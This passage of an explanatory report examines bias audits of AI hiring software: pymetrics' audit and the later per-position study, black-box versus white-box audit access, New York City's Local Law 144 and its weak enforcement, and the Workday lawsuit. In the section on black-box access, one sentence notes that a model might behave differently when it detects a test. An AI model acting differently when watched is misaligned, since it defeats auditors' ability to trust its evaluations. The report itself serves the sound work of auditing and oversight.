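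pymetrics did more testing than the law plainly required. Before releasing a model, it tried the model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, the company adjusted the model or abandoned it. It also said that it checked released models against real applicants and replaced those that failed.

The company's researchers published results for about 400,000 real candidates for 60 jobs. They had the impact ratio for each job but drew their conclusion from the average, which was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones. The standard deviation between jobs was 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, roughly one job in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8.

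pymetrics also paid for an outside audit. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how a team from Northeastern University examined the company's code in summer 2020. The team received the files for seven completed models, five of which pymetrics had picked at random from recent work, and the full data for one. It asked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether models used race or sex as inputs, and whether a client or a careless employee could get a biased model released.

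The auditors tried to break the system by feeding it manipulated data on a client's employees, as a dishonest client might, but they could not produce a biased model without the code flagging it. Nothing in the code, however, stopped a pymetrics employee from skipping the bias test and uploading a model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable. They also found that some groups left more games unfinished than others. pymetrics filled the gaps with typical values, and the auditors confirmed that other ways of filling them made little difference to the impact ratios.

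The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, and they listed the audit's limits. Before starting, they had agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. pymetrics had been interested in combined groups, but according to the article, it might have faced legal disputes if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't recognize. The auditors warned that the reference group might differ from the people who applied for a particular job. They considered the company's checks on models already in use a reasonable safeguard, but did not examine those checks.

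There is no obvious sign that payment influenced the audit's findings. Northeastern University's contract set a fee of $104,465 and gave pymetrics 30 days to review the findings and begin repairs, but did not let it edit them or block publication except to protect proprietary information. According to Wilson's *Algorithm Audits*, the lead auditor published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. The code and data remained confidential. Four pymetrics employees are among the article's authors, but it states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

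The audit gave the company a good reputation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still presents it as an example of "accountable AI done well".

### 4.2 million applications, one position at a time

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, and every other group's ratio is also above 0.8.

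The researchers then examined each position separately, since the US guidelines apply to individual jobs. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the disparity was unlikely to be due to chance, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82, or 10.6 percent, had an adverse impact on them. These positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black people.

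Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the difference. The numbers below are invented.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.58 |
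| Both together | 105 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.88 |

The figure for the finance job is far below the threshold, but the vendor's combined figure meets it. The Black applicants whom the finance model rejected gain nothing from the warehouse model's preference for other Black applicants.

Pooling can also hide a bias when no job favors Black applicants. If the same finance job were combined with nine jobs that recommended 60 percent of both groups, the pooled ratio would be 0.96. This dilution probably mattered at pymetrics, where large biases in the opposite direction were rare. By the same test, only 4 of 877 positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions had an adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7 percent of Asian people's applications. Seventeen positions had an adverse impact on women and one on men.

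If the software had recommended Black applicants for the affected positions as often as it recommended the most-favored group, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations, or about 29 more for every 100 applications.

Anyone who wanted to make the company look better or worse could choose among several accurate figures from the same records.

| Measure for Black applicants | Result |
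|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all applications pooled | 0.90 |
| Impact ratio, averaged over positions | 0.84 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 17.6% |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 10.6% |
| Applications sent to those positions | 25.9% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% |
| Black women's applications sent to positions with adverse impact on Black women | 43.8% |

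The last figure comes from comparing every combination of race and sex, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to do. It is higher partly because this method compares each group with the most successful of a larger number of groups. The 10.6 percent figure is the best guide to how many of the company's models had a problem, and the 25.9 percent figure is the best guide to how often Black applicants encountered one.

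The researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI confuses two of these measures. It says 26 percent of Black applicants applied to affected positions, but that is the share of their applications, and the share of applicants was 31 percent. It also claims that the tools "increase racial bias", which the study cannot show because it did not measure how the same employers would have chosen without the software.

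A low impact ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether employers could justify using the models or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, so many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The researchers think they undercounted the affected positions as a result.

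The 2020 audit was right that the code applied the four-fifths rule to the reference group, as the company claimed. But passing that test did not guarantee that a model would pass with the people who later applied for the job. The auditors had not tested the checks on released models, which were supposed to catch such cases. The records don't show whether pymetrics eventually replaced the 82 models for the affected positions with better ones. If it did, the new models came too late for many of the 39,986 applications that Black people had submitted for those positions.

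Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the results surprised her because the vendor's published audits had led her to expect an example of best practice. She thinks buyers also tend to take such audits at face value.

### Running applicants through every model

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the same people were rejected everywhere. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who applies to several of its clients is judged on the same performance each time. Forty-two models served more than one employer, and an applicant who failed one of these models at one company would automatically fail it at any other company that used it.

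Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. These people might have been applying for unsuitable jobs. To find out what would have happened if applicants had applied elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run the stored game results of a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models. Because the company's systems had changed, only 939 people had usable results.

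At least some models recommended each of the 939 people. The least successful person got 52 recommendations, or about 11 percent. Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they listed the models that had actually judged that person, plus any model that had judged someone else judged by one of those models. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each list to represent a number of applications.

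If ten employers each rejected half of their applicants independently, about one person in 1,000 would be rejected by all ten (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). In the simulation, the share of people rejected everywhere fell below one in 1,000 only after 25 applications. The exact number is uncertain because one in 1,000 is less than one person in a sample of 939, so the result depends on a few people with very low scores.

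The researchers attribute the repeated rejections to employers' reliance on one vendor. For comparison, they took the fictitious applications from the hiring experiment by Kline and colleagues and treated those with the same name and other main characteristics as coming from one person. In that data, repeated rejection was about as common as would be expected if employers had decided independently.

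That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues drew work histories at random, so their invented applicants lacked the lasting strengths and weaknesses that lead even human recruiters working independently to tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the finding of adverse impact.

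A developer could use the same method to look for racial bias. The finance model in the invented example might recommend few Black applicants because it is biased against them, or because those who applied happened to be less suited to the job. Running the same group of people through every model would remove differences between the applicant pools and show which models had unusually wide racial gaps.

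### Who could check the results

pymetrics supplied the data for the study and ran the 495 models itself, so the researchers depended on the company for both. It had no power over what they concluded. Their agreement, which they published, gave it 30 days to read the article and ask them to remove confidential information, but no veto. The agreement also barred them from sharing the records and required them to delete their copy, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis without the company's help.

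Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to a request for comment. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will make other vendors less willing to share data. A vendor can avoid such publicity by keeping its records private, whatever they contain.

The product still gets a yearly audit to comply with New York City's law on hiring software. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarizes the July 2025 audit, in which BABL AI reviewed tests that Harver had run on its applicants from 2024. The published figures again pool all positions. This time the software recommended Black applicants most often, at 59.0 percent, followed by white applicants at 57.1, Hispanic applicants at 54.2 and Asian applicants at 53.9. The lowest impact ratio for any race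 was 0.91.

BABL AI passed the product but stated that it was not certifying the model as "bias-free". Harver's summary of the same audit nevertheless calls its tools "fair and unbiased". The models may well have improved since 2022, but the earlier pooled figures also looked acceptable while 82 positions failed. Harver could show whether any positions still fail by publishing the impact ratio for each one.

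## Audits by outsiders: access, legal duties and enforcement

An *independent audit* is a test whose design, analysis and publication the developer cannot control. An audit by another company, such as BABL AI's audit of Harver's software, does not necessarily meet this definition. How independent an audit is depends on who chose the test, who paid for it, who held the data and who could publish the findings.

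*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, external auditors hired by the company, and third parties it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. But payment is only a rough guide to an auditor's independence. For example, pymetrics paid the Northeastern team but had little power over what it published. Gao and colleagues needed no company's permission to test 14 language models, but they had no data on any employer's real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had such data only because pymetrics agreed to supply it, which other vendors can refuse to do.

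### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box access with two others. *White-box access* lets an auditor examine a model's weights and internal calculations. *Outside-the-box access* covers the training data, documents about how the developers built the system, details of its use and the developers' own test results. For hiring software, the differences are roughly these:

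| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Whether a different name changes the decision on the applications tested | Why it changes, and what happens with untested applications |
| Weights | Whether the model internally distinguishes groups, and whether suppressing the distinction changes its decisions | Who applies, and how employers use the model |
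| Training data and methods | What the developers told the model to predict, and from which examples | How the finished model behaves |
| Deployment records | Which real applicants the software favored and, if employers kept records, how those they hired performed | Whether a different name would have changed a decision |

With black-box access, an auditor can prove that a bias exists by finding cases of it. A random sample can show that such cases are rare, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee there are none. The auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a filter discards some applications before the language model reads them, the auditor sees the rejections but cannot tell whether the filter or the model caused them.

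Access to a model's weights can provide evidence that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users who mention their politics. If the model's internal calculations don't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, it has no basis for treating them differently. The same reasoning applies to an applicant's race, although current tools might miss a distinction the model makes. Finding a distinction is weaker evidence that a bias is present, because a model may represent an applicant's race without using it. An auditor with the weights can check whether the model uses the distinction by suppressing it and running the model again, as Karvonen and Marks did with open-weight models.

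Some faults are easiest to find in the developers' documents. For example, one line about the hospital algorithm's prediction target would have revealed that it predicted cost instead of illness. Cen and Alur describe a similar case at Facebook, where around 2017 a formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which spread emotional content more widely. The public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. But documents can't replace tests, because the same data and training method can produce models that behave differently.

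Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it exposes few secrets and auditors can reuse a standard test after the developer changes the model. They think full access is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes justify more scrutiny. The two groups partly agree, since Cen and Alur accept that querying a model reveals nothing about its developers' intentions or practices. For hiring audits, deployment records are probably a more useful addition than model weights, because disparate impact depends on who applies, which neither queries nor weights can show.

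Cen and Alur also write, too strongly, that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. A firm that can identify an auditor's queries could answer them differently, and a model might also respond differently if it detects a test. More often, the auditor is testing a different system from the one employers use.

### A public model is not the employer's product

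An audit of a public language model can find a gap in scores but can't show whether that gap affects an employer's applicants. The employer adds its own instructions, a job description and perhaps software that extracts text from résumés, and it decides how to use the output. Suppose the model scores the same résumé 71 under the name Greg and 70 under the name Jamal. An employer that interviews everyone above 60 will treat the two alike, but one that requires 71 will reject Jamal.

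Products from specialist vendors vary too. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. The company sells recruiting software to many large companies and is defending a lawsuit over three of its features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to contact. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court that two companies had built these features from different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. An audit that found no bias in one feature at one customer would therefore be weak evidence about the other features or customers.

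Outsiders can test an employer's complete hiring process by sending fictitious applications, as Kline and colleagues did. But the results reflect the combined decisions of the software and the recruiters, which outsiders can't easily separate. To test the software alone, an auditor has to submit applications to the employer's configuration of it, which requires the employer's consent or a law that compels access.

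### New York City's Local Law 144

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three conditions for using such a tool: a bias audit within the past year, public information about that audit, and notice to candidates or employees. The employer or employment agency must meet these conditions even if a vendor built the software.

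The auditor must be independent. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor may choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

The audit consists of outcome statistics. For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. For software that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. The law also doesn't require anyone to change a name on an application and run it again, though an auditor may do more than it requires.

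A ratio based on the median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The reported ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43. The published audit would not include this second ratio.

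The law does not cover age or disability. It also leaves out many tools, because the city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer that says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the cover letter does not need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the scarcity of published audits "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it did not apply.

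### What employers published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city had no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of position. The reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. Some of the others may not have used software the law covers, but industry figures suggest that nearly all use some kind of applicant-tracking software.

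Auditors are supposed to use *historical data* from real applicants, and three quarters of the reports did. The law allows an employer to rely on data pooled from several employers, even if little or none of the data comes from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different companies with many identical figures, which suggests that they described the same analysis. All came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned software from one vendor, HireVue. A job applicant who reads a report based on pooled data usually can't tell how much of it describes the employer she applied to. In 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job.

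An auditor with too little historical data for a statistically significant audit may use *test data*, such as invented applicants. Auditors could have used such data to run paired tests on the real software, but the city gave no guidance on how to construct it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. These scores differ between groups only by chance, whatever the software does, so they provide no evidence about it.

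Missing demographic data is a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The city's rules forbid auditors to estimate race or sex from other information, as Elzayn and colleagues did for taxpayers, so they have to leave these people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a_app* known applicants, of whom the software selected *a_sel*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate *SR* must lie within these limits:

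a_sel/(a_app + x) ≤ SR ≤ (a_sel + x)/(a_app + x)

Suppose software selected 100 of 200 applicants known to be Black and 55 percent of applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. The published impact ratio would be 0.50/0.55, or 0.91. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 100/300 and the ratio would be 0.61. If all 100 were Black and selected, the rate would be 200/300, the highest of any group.

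Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure assumes the worst case for each group in turn, which is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28 percent could still have been below 0.8. Both figures measure uncertainty about the ratios, not how much discrimination occurred.

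Even as published, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of the ratios in an earlier set of 13 reports were above 0.8. Both results can be true because one audit may report dozens of ratios, and a single low one places it among the 53 percent. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, especially in small groups. But one auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of this auditor failing a tool.

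### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the review covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

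Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations involved the quality of audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers posted the results. The city has not confirmed these violations. They write for DCI, which sells such audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that ignored the law altogether.

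The city mostly waited for complaints, which rarely reached it. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75 percent of their calls never got to the responsible department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also have no reason to suspect that software assessed them if the employer doesn't notify them.

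The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to consult the city's technology office and to check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to look systematically for unreported violations or to fully investigate those the state auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but an agency that depends on complaints and misses most of them would be unlikely to have such evidence. DLA Piper expects tougher enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the department's refusals are a reason to doubt that enforcement will be much tougher.

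### The lawsuit against Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that outside researchers could not obtain. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 of his applications through its software had failed. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and that the plaintiffs think Morehouse College on his résumé may have signaled his race. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favored Morehouse graduates, but those were different systems. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claims of disparate impact to proceed.

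In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law and a claim that Workday's software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

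Workday denies the claims. It told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. In January 2026, the plaintiffs complained that they were still waiting for bias audit documents and data (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2026). In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's attorneys had curated it. The public therefore cannot see the evidence behind the company's conclusion. The ruling may encourage other companies to test more freely, since a bad result is less likely to end up in a lawsuit, but it also lets them keep results private by having their lawyers run the tests.

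In November 2026, Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of its filings, Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its software scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the records Workday had to provide contain no ages. A paired test would not need applicants' ages, because an auditor could change the graduation dates on invented résumés. The test could show that the software responds to signs of age, but not how many real applicants over 40 it disadvantaged, which is the main issue in a disparate impact claim.

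Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, and a list of rejections cannot show whether employers that used the features rejected applicants at a higher rate. Testing that would require comparing selection rates using the employers' records.

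The judge will hear arguments about the group claims on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software is biased.

### Duties in California, Colorado and the European Union

Most other rules on hiring software rely on companies to assess themselves. The table compares New York City's law with California's October 2025 employment regulations, the original version of Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the EU AI Act of 2024.

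| Rule | Who must test | Who may see the results | Is self-assessment enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer, through an independent auditor | Everyone, in summary | No |
| California | Nobody, but tests can be evidence in court | Opposing parties, unless privilege applies | Yes |
| Colorado (as passed) | The employer, in a yearly impact assessment | The attorney general, on request | Yes |
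| European Union | The developer | Regulators, on request | Yes, for hiring software |

California's regulations give companies a reason to test for bias but don't require it. In a discrimination case, a court may consider whether the company tested, how well and how recently it tested, and how it responded to the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. A company that relies on its tests as a defense will generally have to disclose them, including data it might otherwise withhold as privileged.

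The EU AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their data for possible biases. Developers may certify most of this software themselves, but regulators can demand the documentation and training data and, if those are not enough, the source code. European regulators therefore have deeper access than New York's auditors if they use these powers. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its own law to June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite. Companies should check the current text and dates of both laws.

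US federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order in April 2025 told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. The order left the laws in place, so private lawsuits like his now matter more.

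### Objections to outside audits

The cost of an audit, which companies object to, varies enormously with the kind of audit. Querying a language model costs very little, whereas Northeastern's examination of pymetrics cost more than $100,000. A small employer could hardly afford an examination like that for every job, but it could share the cost of testing a product with the vendor's other customers, provided that the report also gave separate results for each employer and job with enough applicants. Governments can also lower costs. If the city had required employers to file their reports in one place, Gerchick and colleagues would not have spent hundreds of hours looking for them.

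Trade secrets are a more serious concern when auditors want weights or training methods. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit leaks. A developer can let auditors run analyses on its servers without copying the model, or give them a mock model for developing tests, which the developer then runs on the real one. Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts with penalties for disclosure. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's staff. They accept that nobody has yet built remote access that is both secure and flexible enough for thorough audits.

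Bias audits can conflict with privacy because measuring disparate impact requires knowing the race, sex or age of real people. Applicants may reasonably not want an employer's contractor to have this information. Auditors can reduce the risk by running their calculations on the company's computers and keeping only the totals for each group. This does not help when applicants never stated their race, and a rule against estimating it protects their privacy but makes the audit less informative. Paired tests avoid the problem because they use invented applicants.

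The hardest objection to answer is that auditors depend on the companies they judge. Casper and colleagues warn that companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, which pushes all auditors to lower their standards. New York's law allows this kind of shopping around. Gerchick and colleagues compared employers' 2023 and 2024 reports where they could, and found that almost all of these employers had kept the same auditor. This is consistent with employers favouring lenient auditors but doesn't prove it, since they might equally have stayed for convenience.

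Other fields have rules that partly protect auditors' independence. After accounting scandals, the United States created a public board to oversee financial auditors and passed rules on conflicts of interest. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, requires yearly independent audits and bars a company from using the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Under these rules, companies still choose and pay their auditors. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors itself and charging companies a fixed fee, so that an auditor would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

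Auditors can also miss problems if they work completely separately from developers. After the research organization METR tested an Anthropic model for dangerous abilities, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more worrying behavior if it had known more about METR's methods. An auditor of hiring software may likewise need the vendor to explain how a score works or why records are missing. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers answer specific requests for help, so the auditor still decides what to test.
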